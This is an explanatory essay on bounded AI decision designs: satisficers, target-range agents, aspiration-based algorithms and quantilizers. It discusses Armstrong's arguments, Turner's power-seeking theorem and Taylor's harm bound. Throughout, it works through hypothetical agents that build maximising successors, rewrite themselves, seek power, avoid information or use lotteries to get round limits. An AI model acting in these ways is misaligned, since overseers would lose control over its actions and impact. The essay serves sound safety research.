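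Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would behave as a maximiser anyway in many situations. If it couldn't work out all the right policies beforehand, it might also turn itself into a maximiser as a precaution. One commenter pointed out that the two still differ when several policies clear the threshold, because the agent can then choose among them in its original way. With a target of 8.5, for instance, Sally could adopt either policy. An agent that chooses policies in advance acts like a maximiser only when its threshold is close to the best it can achieve.

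### What a contented agent would do

One reader raised a more basic objection, that a satisficer might stay as it is if its expected utility is already high enough. The reply in the thread was that becoming a maximiser would in itself meet the threshold, but staying a satisficer might not, because an agent content just to remain a satisficer would never get anything done. This reply is unconvincing because it treats staying a satisficer as an alternative to doing the job. The pink-car AI can stay a satisficer *and* paint the car, and if that gives it a 0.96 chance of success, it has met its threshold.

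A different commenter accepted that a satisficer above its threshold has no incentive to change, but expected satisficers to often be below their thresholds. A satisficer in that position would need more ability to reach its threshold, and a maximising successor might provide it. How often this happens depends on how high the designers set the threshold, since the AI has many acceptable plans without a successor when the threshold is low and may have none when it is high.

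Indifference isn't much protection, however, which is why Arbital calls the satisficer reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Suppose that each time a satisficer rewrites itself, there is a 1% chance that it picks a maximiser as its successor. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 upgrades, and over 99% after 500. A maximiser would hardly ever choose to turn back into a satisficer, since by Armstrong's inequality it would expect to do no better. Over many upgrades, an AI that is indifferent to becoming a maximiser could therefore become one almost as surely as an AI that prefers to.

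Some readers suggested that a satisficer might prefer to stay one because it avoids risk. One of them expected a satisficer to choose 20 paperclips for certain over a 90% chance of an astronomically large number. But if the threshold is 20, both options meet it in expectation, so the agent would need a tie-breaker, as someone pointed out in reply. A capped-utility maximiser would prefer the safe option. With a cap of 20, it values the certain paperclips at 20 and the gamble at 0.9 × 20 = 18. When a reader raised risk more generally, Armstrong agreed that a satisficer could be more risk-averse than a maximiser, but said this was exactly what made it worse at maximising expected utility. His answer defends the inequality, but doesn't give a satisficer that has already met its threshold a reason to care about it.

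According to a reply in the thread, a satisficer would not break the tie by favouring the option most likely to keep it satisfied, because it looks for an action that meets the threshold now and does not aim to keep meeting it. If its designers also required that its expected utility never fall below the threshold, the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off. Suppose the pink-car AI puts its chance of success at 0.96. Inspecting the paint might reveal a blister and lower that estimate to 0.5, but the AI can avoid that drop by never looking.

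Another reader objected to Armstrong's definition, arguing that he had given his agent a maximiser's utility function and added contentment outside it, so the agent would naturally discard the contentment. The reader compared this to defining an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. If the utility function itself stopped rising at 9 expected paperclips, the reader said, the agent would be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replied that satisficing means settling for less than one might ideally prefer, and that the reader was describing a maximiser with a bounded utility function. They eventually agreed that the dispute was about words.

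The reader's comparison overstates the agent's incentive to remove its restraint. The honest man gains something he values when he suspends the law, but a satisficer gains nothing by exceeding its threshold. Armstrong's satisficer already uses the reader's revised measure, min(E[paperclips], 9). Under that measure, the agent may rewrite itself but has no reason to prefer doing so when it already has enough.

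Giving a satisficer several goals doesn't remove its indifference either, but it could make harmful plans less likely to be acceptable. One reader thought that an agent with thresholds for hundreds of things people care about would find it hard to meet them all while ruining everything else. Someone replied by trying to reduce such an agent to a satisficer with a single goal. Its one measure would be the smallest of its surpluses over the separate thresholds, and the expected value of that measure would have to be above zero.

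The combined test is stricter than the separate ones. Suppose an agent needs more than 10 pink cars and more than 10 watered plants on average, and its plan will produce either 13 cars and 9 plants or 9 cars and 13 plants, with equal chances. It expects 11 of each, so the plan meets both thresholds separately. But one goal is certain to end up 1 below its threshold, so the plan fails the combined test. The reader's main point still holds, though any safety comes from a well-chosen set of goals. The agent would also accept a maximising successor that could meet all the thresholds.

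Computing costs might also deter an agent from becoming a maximiser. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* defined a satisficer as an agent that counts every cost, including that of its own calculations, so that it values *p* paperclips made at cost *c* at *p* − *c*. Such an agent would know that being a maximiser has a high cost. But it is itself a maximiser with a wider utility function, and it would still hand its work to a strong optimiser if the optimiser's costs didn't count. Other readers proposed penalising any excess over the target, which turns the threshold into a target range and changes the agent's decision rule.

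### Undefined behaviour

One reader of the 2011 argument thought that a sufficiently good way of choosing among acceptable options might even make a satisficer safe. Another replied that a maximiser also has to choose when two options are equally good, but exact ties are rare for a maximiser and very common for a satisficer. Requiring the agent to reach its threshold as fast as possible doesn't help, because minimising the time taken makes it a maximiser again.

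Armstrong returned to this problem in 2015. The online forum LessWrong has an index page, *Satisficer*, that lists four of his posts from that March and April, beginning with one on satisficers' undefined behaviour. By then he thought the real problem with satisficers was that their behaviour is undefined, rather than that they "want" to become maximisers. People imagine an agent that does the minimum required to reach a goal without telling it what "minimum required" means.

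He illustrated this with an agent whose utility function is deliberately absurd. Utility rises with the square of the number of paperclips, then faster after 10¹⁰⁰ of them, then more slowly after 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and eventually depends on human frowns as well. The agent needs an expected utility of only 0.5, which it can get by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. The strange parts of the utility function make no difference at that level, so it might seem that the agent would press the button and stop.

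That plan meets the threshold, but so do others. The agent could rewrite itself as a program whose only purpose is to press the button. It could also become a maximiser of its own utility function, which would press the button too. Armstrong added that it could become a maximiser of almost any *other* function *v*. If pressing the button makes any difference to *v*, then either *v* or −*v* is higher if the button is pressed, so one of the two maximisers will press it. Or the agent could send out a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese and press the button afterwards.

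This example goes further than the 2011 inequality, which concerned only successors that share the agent's utility function. A satisficer's rule also permits successors with different goals, as long as they meet its target along the way. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become a cream-cheese maximiser because it would lose nearly all the paperclips it could otherwise have made. A satisficer that needs only one paperclip could accept the change, provided the cream-cheese maximiser still made one.

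A maximiser's behaviour is also easier to predict than a satisficer's. One commenter on the post noted that a maximiser has to choose the best available option, which is determined by the problem, while a satisficer's choice depends on details of its search that may have nothing to do with the problem. Two satisficers with the same goal and threshold could therefore act very differently, and we would learn little about one by testing the other.

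Armstrong concluded that designers have to deliberately build in any restraint they want, such as a minimal impact on the world. Six days later, he followed the post with "Defining a limited satisficer" and "Creating a satisficer".

### Counting the acceptable outcomes

Armstrong's list shows that a satisficer can find dangerous plans acceptable, but not how likely it is to pick one. The AI researcher Alexander Turner took up that question in November 2021. He and his colleagues had already proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal behaviour tends to involve gaining power, which includes staying alive and keeping options open. Turner found that this result did not depend on optimality and also held for satisficers.

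*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the idea with Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the ghost, the cherry and the apple in six ways. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them, so a maximiser dies in those two cases and survives in the other four.

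Turner's satisficer picks at random, with equal probability, from all the options that reach its threshold. The table applies this rule to the same six assignments.

| Threshold | Outcomes it accepts | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | The one worth 10 | 4 cases | 0 | 2 cases | 2/3 |
| 3 | Those worth 10 and 5 | 2 cases | 4 cases | 0 | 2/3 |
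| 0 | All three | 6 cases | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Lowering the threshold changes Pac-Man's chance of survival under individual assignments of utility, but not the average over all six. Across the six assignments, each outcome has each utility equally often, so the agent picks each outcome equally often. Two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive, so his average chance of survival is two-thirds. If 999 out of 1,000 outcomes required him to survive, the average would be 99.9%, for a satisficer as well as a maximiser.

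The general theorem concerns any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *n*-retargetable from A to B if there are *n* ways of shuffling the setting that each turn any version favouring A into one favouring B. The new versions must be among the settings under consideration, and no two of the *n* shuffles may ever produce the same version. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if these conditions hold, then among all the shuffled versions of any setting,

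(number of versions favouring B) ≥ *n* × (number of versions favouring A)

where a version favours B if it makes the agent more likely to end up in B than in A. The proof is a count. Each version that favours A leads to *n* versions that favour B, and no version appears twice. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost and B contains the two fruits. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's, or with the apple's, makes *n* equal to 2. The first row of the table meets the bound exactly, with four cases against two.

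The theorem covers agents that minimise expected utility and agents that choose completely at random, but not a "stubborn" procedure that always picks the ghost whatever its setting. According to Turner, every procedure that chooses only by the expected utility of its options is retargetable in this way when B is a larger set containing several copies of A. A satisficer's threshold therefore doesn't exempt it. He suggested that a designer could escape the theorem by using a procedure with a built-in bias towards ordinary behaviour, such as imitating people.

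A satisficer that selected small physical actions at random would be fairly harmless because it would be incompetent, but one that selected outcomes at random and pursued them competently would not be. A Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost. If he chooses a final outcome at random and steers towards it, he usually has to survive for a long time to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli draw a similar distinction in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible first moves. A procedure that selects moves by their immediate reward will favour the four moves other than "down" in at least four times as many cases as it favours "down". But if "down" is the only move that keeps the player alive, a procedure that selects later outcomes will tend to choose it.

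Gaining power in this sense is different from building a maximiser. Turner thought researchers distrusted satisficers mainly because of speculation about maximising successors, and had overlooked that most outcomes of a rich environment are available only to an agent that has gained a lot of power. But the same reasoning applies to successors. If a strong optimiser would make possible many outcomes that the satisficer couldn't reach by itself, then most of the outcomes the satisficer might accept could involve building one.

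### Whose goals does the theorem count?

Thorstad questions how much we can learn about real AI systems from theorems of this kind. He lists Turner and Tadepalli's among those about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, rather than power over people. Pac-Man, for example, can escape a ghost without taking anything from anyone. To conclude that AI might permanently disempower humanity, one would also have to show that agents will pursue such aims to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

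He also objects that the earlier theorem assumes almost nothing about an AI's designers. Turner and colleagues show that shuffling a desirable reward function can produce many undesirable ones, but designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. The later theorem also counts shuffled settings, so the objection applies to satisficers too. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) restates the theorem and keeps the condition that shuffled rewards must stay within the set under consideration. If designers would only ever use a narrow range of goals, the necessary shuffles may fall outside that range, in which case the theorem does not apply.

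In the Pac-Man example, suppose the ghost stands for being switched off and the designers want the AI to accept this. They give being switched off a utility of 10, which leaves only two of the six utility assignments. A maximiser now always accepts being switched off. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 does so only half the time, because the outcome worth 5 is equally acceptable. A loose threshold can therefore make the AI less safe when the designers choose the goal well.

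Turner had a partial answer to the point about designers. He thought that if there are many more ways to get a goal wrong than to get it right, it is more likely that the designers have got it wrong. Thorstad holds that the difficulty of choosing a good reward function needs its own argument. He seems right, since we can't tell how often competent people make mistakes by counting the mistakes they could make.

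A satisficer that picks at random can be dangerous even if its designers choose the right goal. Suppose the pink-car AI can think of 1,000 plans that reach its threshold, of which 50 are quiet and 950 involve seizing something first. It then has a 95% chance of picking a dangerous plan. That figure depends heavily on how the AI lists its plans. If it listed each quiet plan separately in 100 shades of pink, there would be 5,000 quiet plans and the chance would fall to about 16%. Designers would need to control the list or how the AI chooses from it, and a threshold on expected utility does neither.

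Thorstad also argues that power-seeking theorems often treat an AI as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. This complaint fits the model of a satisficer used here, since it would be odd for an AI that could seize a city to decide whether to do so by drawing lots. A real system would probably have habits or other preferences that settled the choice, and these might favour quiet plans. But they would be additions to the satisficer's rule, and their effect would depend on what they were.

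Thorstad suggests one such addition while discussing a different theorem. An AI could estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally catastrophic, and ignore any act for which this probability was too high. A satisficer with a reliable filter would reject plans to seize a city before checking whether they were good enough. It would also reject a dangerous successor, if it could foresee what the successor would do.

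## An agent that aims for a range

A satisficer may build a maximiser because it has no upper limit on the expected utility of the plans it accepts. An obvious repair is to add one. Suppose the pink-car AI has to keep its chance of success between 0.94 and 0.97. This range allows it to paint the car once, with a 0.96 chance of success. It rules out building a maximiser, at 0.9999, but also the harmless option of inspecting the paint and touching it up, at 0.98.

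In 2017, Armstrong used an agent of this kind as a counterexample to the claim that almost any agent able to modify itself will become a maximiser. The agent in *Agents that don't become maximisers* maximises f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f rises in some places and falls in others. In his example, f is 1 when E(U) is strictly between 4 and 6, and 0 otherwise.

The same formula describes a satisficer if we replace f with a function g that is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. Since g never falls, raising a plan's E(U) never lowers its score, so a satisficer can always accept what a maximiser would choose. But f falls again at 6, so a maximiser's choice can score 0 while a plan with a lower E(U) scores 1.

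As with the satisficer and the capped-utility maximiser, it matters whether the agent averages before or after applying the function. An agent that maximised E(f(U)) would be an ordinary maximiser with f(U) as its utility function. A coin toss that yields a U of either 0 or 10 has an average of 5, so it fully satisfies Armstrong's agent, but it is worthless to the E(f(U)) maximiser because neither 0 nor 10 is in the range. That maximiser aims for the actual outcome to be in the range, so, like the AI that has to make exactly a thousand paperclips, it can always check again to become more certain that it has succeeded.

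Armstrong's agent has no such reason to continue. A reader asked what would stop it from gathering resources to make its chance of staying in the range 99.999% instead of 99.9%. According to the reply, an agent with a range of 0.8 to 1 has hit its target once it has a plan with a 90% chance of success. Any doubt about its sensors or arithmetic just lowers that figure to, say, 89%, which is still in the range. The agent may gather resources, but its rule doesn't require it to.

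### A choice that no maximiser would make

Armstrong's agent has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. One action, chosen uniformly at random, becomes unavailable, and the agent picks one of the other two. A deterministic policy specifies a choice for each of the three possible pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 of them. Six follow a ranking of the actions. The other two have circular, or intransitive, preferences, like Omohundro's driver with his three cities. One picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other does the reverse.

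The table gives the average utility of each policy in this game and in a second version, where the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11.

| Policy | Average with 0, 5 and 10 | Average with 0, 4 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle: low over middle, middle over high, high over low | 5 | 5 |
| The reverse circle | 5 | 5 |
| High, then middle, then low (a maximiser of U) | 8.33 | 8.67 |
| High, then low, then middle | 6.67 | 7.33 |
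| Middle, then high, then low | 6.67 | 6.33 |
| Middle, then low, then high | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| Low, then high, then middle | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Low, then middle, then high | 1.67 | 1.33 |

Across the three pairs, a circular policy takes each action exactly once, so in the first game it averages (0 + 5 + 10) ÷ 3 = 5. Every ranking differs from a circular policy by one choice, which moves the average by 5/3 or 10/3. The range extends only 1 either side of 5, so all six rankings have averages outside it.

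A maximiser of U, or of any other function that ranks the three actions, therefore fails. Only a maximiser that is indifferent between all three might succeed. It could pick at random, which also averages 5, but it would rate all eight policies equally, and six of them fail.

The result depends on where the range lies, because a ceiling close to the best achievable result excludes very little. If the range ran from 8 to 9, only the maximiser of U, out of the eight, would succeed, so an agent that had to choose among them beforehand would have to become a maximiser of U.

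The argument also covers only utility functions that assign values to the actions themselves. A function that depended on which action had been removed could reward exactly the choices that form a circle. A maximiser of that function would average 5, so Armstrong's agent could become one. The ceiling limits only U, so an agent with a range could also become a cream-cheese maximiser, as a satisficer could, if its successor would reliably make about five paperclips.

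### Waiting, and rewriting in advance

In the first game, the agent can succeed without going round in circles or changing itself. It waits to see which action disappears. If 5 remains, it takes 5. If 0 and 10 remain, it tosses a coin to choose between them, which also gives 5 on average. It can reach the range with any pair, so what it will want to do later agrees with what it wants now.

With 0, 4 and 11, waiting no longer works reliably. If the agent is left with 4 and 11, it can average 5 by taking 11 one time in seven. If it is left with 0 and 11, it can average 5 by taking 11 five times in eleven. But with 0 and 4 it can't get above 4, which is just outside the range. Both actions then score 0 under f, so the agent has no reason under its rule to prefer either. If it tosses a coin, it averages 2 on that pair and (2 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 4 over the whole game, which is also just outside the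 range.

Armstrong concludes that the agent would want to modify itself before the game starts. It could adopt one of the circular policies, or make a much smaller change by committing to take 4 when left with 0 and 4. The smaller change would raise the overall average to (4 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3, or about 4.67. The agent could not become a maximiser of U, since that would average 8.67.

So an agent can refuse to become a maximiser and still change in other ways. A commenter on the post calls the design "highly unstable" and expects the agent to turn into something else very quickly in most situations. Safety then depends heavily on what the agent becomes, and the rule requires only that the new version's average for U be in the range.

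### Reaching the average by extreme means

Armstrong saw some sense in the design because a ceiling seems to rule out the extreme policy that a satisficer is free to follow. But he conceded that the agent could still mix that policy with a random inefficient one.

This is a serious gap for the pink-car AI. Suppose it draws a random number and, with probability 0.955, builds a maximiser to paint the car, and otherwise does nothing. Its chance of success is 0.955 × 0.9999, or about 0.955, which is in the middle of its range. So a rule that rules out simply building a maximiser allows a 95.5% chance of building one. The AI could also build one for certain if it hampered the work, for instance by supplying paint with a 4.5% chance of peeling off. Lowering the range to around 0.5 would reduce the lottery's chance of producing a maximiser to about half, but then the car would get painted only half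 the time.

One reader proposed giving f two inputs, the average and the variance (how widely outcomes spread around their average), with a range for each. This helps when the quantity can become very large. An agent that needs an average of five paperclips could run a scheme with a 1 in 200 chance of making a thousand, but that scheme has a variance of 4,975, compared with 0 for simply making five. A low limit on variance would exclude it. The limit doesn't help with the pink car, because there are only two outcomes and the variance depends entirely on the chance of success. A careful paint job and a lottery over building a maximiser have the same variance if each has a 0.955 chance of success. The limit also wouldn't exclude a powerful optimiser that reliably made five paperclips.

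### Reasons not to look

New information can push an estimate out of the range. Suppose the pink-car AI has painted the car and puts its chance of success at 0.955, then inspects the paint and finds it perfect. Its estimate rises to 0.9999, above the range, so under its rule it now prefers to take a small risk of spoiling the car. If it had not inspected the paint, it could have left the car alone.

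Armstrong points out that an agent that can modify itself before it learns something never loses by learning it, because it could rewrite itself to ignore the information. Without that ability, it may do better to stay ignorant or to forget. In the game with 0, 4 and 11, suppose the agent doesn't know which action is which. Any action it picks is then worth 5 on average, which is in the range. If it does know, it may be left with only 0 and 4. It would therefore gain by erasing the labels before the draw, so that its later self would choose blindly.

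The discussion of the post then turned to agents that want their own *beliefs* to fall in a range. One example is an agent that wants to give a claim a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, when a video exists that would settle the matter. If its probability is already 0.5, it should avoid the video. If its probability is 0.3, it can't expect to raise it by looking for favourable evidence, because the average of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards must equal its current belief. But it can influence how those possible beliefs are spread around the average. It might get someone unreliable to watch the video and describe it vaguely, in a way that leaves it at 0.5 with probability 0.2 and at 0.25 with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.3, but the agent now has a 20% chance of landing in its range.

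Another reader thought the agent might teach itself to trust a news source that always favoured a particular plan. The reply was that the agent would have to decide this while it was still unbiased, when it knew that the source's support was weak evidence for the plan.

These cases go a little beyond Armstrong's agent, whose rule applies to the estimate it has when it acts. That agent cares about its later estimates only because they affect its later choices. Designers who wanted the agent to *remain* in the range would give it a reason to care about the later estimates themselves. It might then destroy itself to keep its estimate where it was, as might a satisficer that must never fall below its threshold. One reader wondered whether this was a fault in an AI meant to limit itself.

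### Goals without a utility function

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has developed the idea of a target range much further. Its agents pursue target ranges for outcomes, called aspirations. For example, an AI that managed the climate might be asked to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP.

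Armstrong's agent has a ceiling but still uses a utility function. Heitzig's team wants to do without a utility function, arguing that an AI that tries to increase any measure will find ways to do so that nobody intended. Their agent instead tracks a quantity such as temperature, a client's weight or a stock of apples, without treating more of it as better.

*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* uses the example of a robot butler that goes shopping about once a week. The household eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep 5 in reserve. If *x* apples are left, the household sets the aspiration at 21 + (5 − *x*), so with 3 left the butler should bring home 23. The simplest version of the method requires only that the *expected* number equal the aspiration, since small errors will cancel out over many weeks.

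Meeting such a goal is easy in principle. The agent works out the highest and lowest averages it could achieve, and if the aspiration lies between them, some lottery between maximising and minimising will have exactly that average. The team rejects this method as catastrophic. An AI asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might use a weighted lottery between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Armstrong conceded this gap, and the team's main algorithm tries to close it by choosing moderate actions one step at a time.

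### Passing an aspiration from step to step

In a worked example, the butler has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a one-third chance of arriving after the market closes. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. For each action, the butler computes the lowest and highest averages that would still be possible afterwards. The aspiration it would then adopt is the value in that interval closest to 2.5.

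| First action | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Aspiration after choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The butler then picks two candidate actions, one with an aspiration of at most 2.5 and one with an aspiration of at least 2.5. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average 2.5. If the candidates are staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

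If the candidates are staying at home and public transport, the butler takes public transport for certain, because that action already matches the aspiration. But it has to allow for the days when it arrives too late. Its aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if it reaches the market, it sets its new aspiration a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75, and buys two packs a quarter of the time. It reaches the market two-thirds of the time, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

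The team proves that this always works if the agent's model of the world is correct and its initial aspiration is achievable. The proof works backwards from the final step and shows that each rescaling preserves the average.

However, the guarantee does not keep the agent moderate. When the aspiration lies outside the interval an action allows, the algorithm moves it to the nearest end, and from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. The butler that walks becomes a minimiser of apples, which here just means it buys one pack. The team suggests computing the intervals from two policies that are more moderate, so that even the ends are not extreme, but someone would have to supply those policies.

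*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024; corrected February 2025) extends the method to several quantities at once. An aspiration can then be a region, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture of apples and oranges for at most one euro each. For *d* quantities, the agent uses *d* + 1 reference policies, whose results mark the corners of a region that is guaranteed to be reachable. At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks the aspiration to fit inside that region.

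In this framework, a satisficer is an agent whose range extends up to the best achievable average. As the range shrinks from step to step, its upper end can drop below the best average still possible, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may end up with a true ceiling. It can therefore drift away from maximising, whereas Armstrong's satisficers drifted towards it. But the algorithm makes this change automatically, so the change doesn't show what the agent would do if it could choose its own successor.

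### Using the freedom for safety

Many policies can satisfy an aspiration, whereas usually only one or a few maximise a quantity. Heitzig's team wants to use this freedom to select safer policies. In Dima and colleagues' version, the agent first picks any one of its available actions, then mixes in others that pull the average back towards the aspiration. It gives the first action as much probability as the aspiration allows. Safety criteria can guide the choice of that first action.

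One criterion measures how far the agent's policy departs from a default, such as what people do in similar tasks. Another, which the paper calls disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. When every action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of different futures still open to the agent. This criterion is meant to keep the agent away from states where a fault could do a lot of damage.

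The paper advises against minimising any of these scores, because a faulty safety score can mislead an optimiser just as a faulty goal can. Instead, the agent chooses at random, with a bias towards actions with low scores. In the simplest setting, an action's probability is proportional to exp(−score). If painting the car leaves 2 futures open and building a strong optimiser leaves 1,000, the agent will select building the optimiser as its free choice about one time in 500. After about 350 such decisions, it is more likely than not to have made that choice at least once. A stronger bias would make this rarer, but the agent would then rely more heavily on the score.

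Choosing a good score is difficult. Heitzig's team tried two simple ones on an agent that aimed for 14 apples in a week and could harvest at most six a day. The first penalised extreme aspirations, and the agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and none after that. The second penalised large daily harvests, and the agent did nothing for four days before harvesting two, six and six. Both scores were meant to prevent extreme actions, but they led to two days of maximum effort because they accounted for only one step ahead. Disordering potential takes the whole future into account.

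Turner and Tadepalli's theorem would cover an agent that picked at random among all policies that meet its aspiration, just as it covers a satisficer. A criterion that favours quiet policies can provide the built-in bias that Turner suggested as a way out. The safety then comes from the criterion, and the range contributes by leaving the agent a choice of policies.

The published tests are small and mostly concern the mathematics. Dima and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in random environments with ten time steps and two actions at each step. The average number of attempts needed to find suitable reference policies stayed below 2*d* + 1, where *d* is the number of quantities, so it grows slowly. In a sample run on a five-by-five grid, the aspiration shrank smoothly to a single point inside the original region. In earlier experiments, reported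 in *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, agents that learn by trial and error showed promise in simple repeated gambles but fell short in more complex settings. None of these experiments gave an agent the chance to modify itself or build another.

### Other agents as part of the environment

The team says it has not solved the problem of successors. A footnote in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* says that an agent might "outsource" maximisation, or cause it in some other way, and links this to reflective stability. The designers would need a further rule along the lines of "do not cause maximization by other agents", which the footnote puts outside the project's scope for now. The post also treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment and assumes that programmers have fixed its decision algorithm in advance. An agent in this model has no action that would rewrite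 its own code, so the guarantees don't cover whether it would do so if it could.

Building another agent is easier to represent, since a second agent can count as part of the environment. The basic algorithm then treats building one like any other action. With an aspiration of 0.955 for the pink car, the AI could choose "do nothing" and "build a maximiser" as its two candidates and build the maximiser with probability 0.955, and the guarantee would still hold exactly. The safety criteria would determine whether the AI did this, and disordering potential might not rule it out. A helper that took orders from the AI would score badly because it would increase the AI's power to cause disorder, but a guard that ignored the AI and kept the world in one fixed, predictable state could score well.

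The framework offers a way to write the missing rule. Dima and colleagues show that an aspiration can set a minimum probability for desirable events and a maximum for undesirable ones. A designer could require at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car and at most a 0.001 chance that the task ends with a new strong optimiser in existence. A lottery with a 0.955 chance of building one would then be unacceptable, even if it met the first requirement. The limit would have to be strict, since an AI that took a 0.001 chance on every task would have nearly a 10% chance of building an optimiser within a hundred tasks. Like any ban on successors, the limit would also depend on the AI recognising a strong optimiser.

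## An agent that picks at random from the better options

A quantilizer limits how unusual its behaviour can be. Its designers give it a trusted distribution of ordinary behaviour, and it can make any option at most a fixed number of times more likely than that distribution does. If people almost never build a strong optimiser to get a car painted, the quantilizer will rarely build one either. A target range lacks this protection because it limits only the average result of a plan, which an agent can reach by very unusual means, such as a lottery that usually builds a maximiser.

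Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop, while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes a quantilizer based on human behaviour as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. Its utility function steers it towards good results, and the human distribution keeps it close to familiar methods. LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* calls the design more of a theoretical tool than something practical to build.

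### How the draw works

The designers first choose a base distribution, which gives a probability to every action the agent might take. For the pink-car AI, this could be a model of what people do when asked to paint a car. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and goes down the list from the top until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last action would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

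Suppose most people paint the car in a hurry, a few inspect their work, and one in a million builds a maximiser to do the job. The table shows how often a quantilizer would choose each option.

| Option | Chance of a pink car | Base distribution | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint in a hurry | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint the car once, with care | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 |
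| Paint it, inspect it, touch it up | 0.98 | 0.049999 | 0.49999 | 0.9999 |
| Build a maximiser and give it the job | 0.9999 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

With q = 0.1, the two best options cover 5% of the base distribution, and careful painting supplies the other 5%. Each share then grows tenfold, so the total is 1 again. The chance of a pink car rises from about 0.925 for the people to 0.97, and with q = 0.01 it reaches 0.98. With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximiser restricted to things people sometimes do, and at q = 0.000001 the agent in the table always builds the maximiser.

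The way plans are listed affects the choices of a satisficer that picks at random, but not those of a quantilizer. If one plan is split into 100 versions that differ only in their shade of pink, the versions share the original plan's probability under the base distribution, so the total stays the same. The base distribution also provides the built-in bias towards ordinary behaviour that Turner suggested as a way around his theorem.

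### The bound

Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. An action above the cut-off has its probability divided by q. One below the cut-off drops to zero, and one at the cut-off keeps only part of its share. In every case,

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Now suppose each action does some harm h(a) that the utility function leaves out, where h(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

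(expected harm under the quantilizer) ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) ÷ q

If ordinary painters cause an average of £2 of unforeseen damage per job, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most £20 on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most £200. The designers only have to know that the damage is small on average when people do the work, not which actions cause it or what kind of damage it is.

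A maximiser has no such guarantee. If all of the damage comes from the one-in-a-million option, that option does £2 million of damage each time someone takes it, and a maximiser that ranks it highest will take it every time. Arbital describes quantilizing as the right response to an adversary who can make some outcomes arbitrarily bad, provided that the ordinary course of events stays tolerable. The adversary will put the harm wherever the agent concentrates its choices, so the agent should spread them out.

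MIRI reports that Taylor also showed quantilizing to be optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, a quantilizer gets the highest possible expected utility by raising the probability of the best action to its limit, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1.

### When the guarantee holds

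In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), Ryan Carey divides an action's true value into the score the agent can see and a hidden part the designers failed to write down. He assumes that the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that the hidden part isn't too bad on average when people act. This allows the designers to forget to mention a mistake, provided they don't often make it themselves. The strategy with the best worst case then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be.

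| Hidden effects of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Any amount of harm, but only limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Any amount of benefit, but only limited harm | Maximising or imitating, depending on the numbers |
| No limit on harm or benefit | Imitating |

The limit on benefits matters because large benefits and large harms can cancel out in an average. Suppose half of all painters have habits that save the neighbours £100 per job, and the other half have habits that cost them £100. The average hidden effect is zero. But if the costly painters also produce slightly better paintwork, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only them, and would then cost the neighbours £100 on every job. Without a limit on the hidden benefits, this loss could be arbitrarily large even if the average were still zero.

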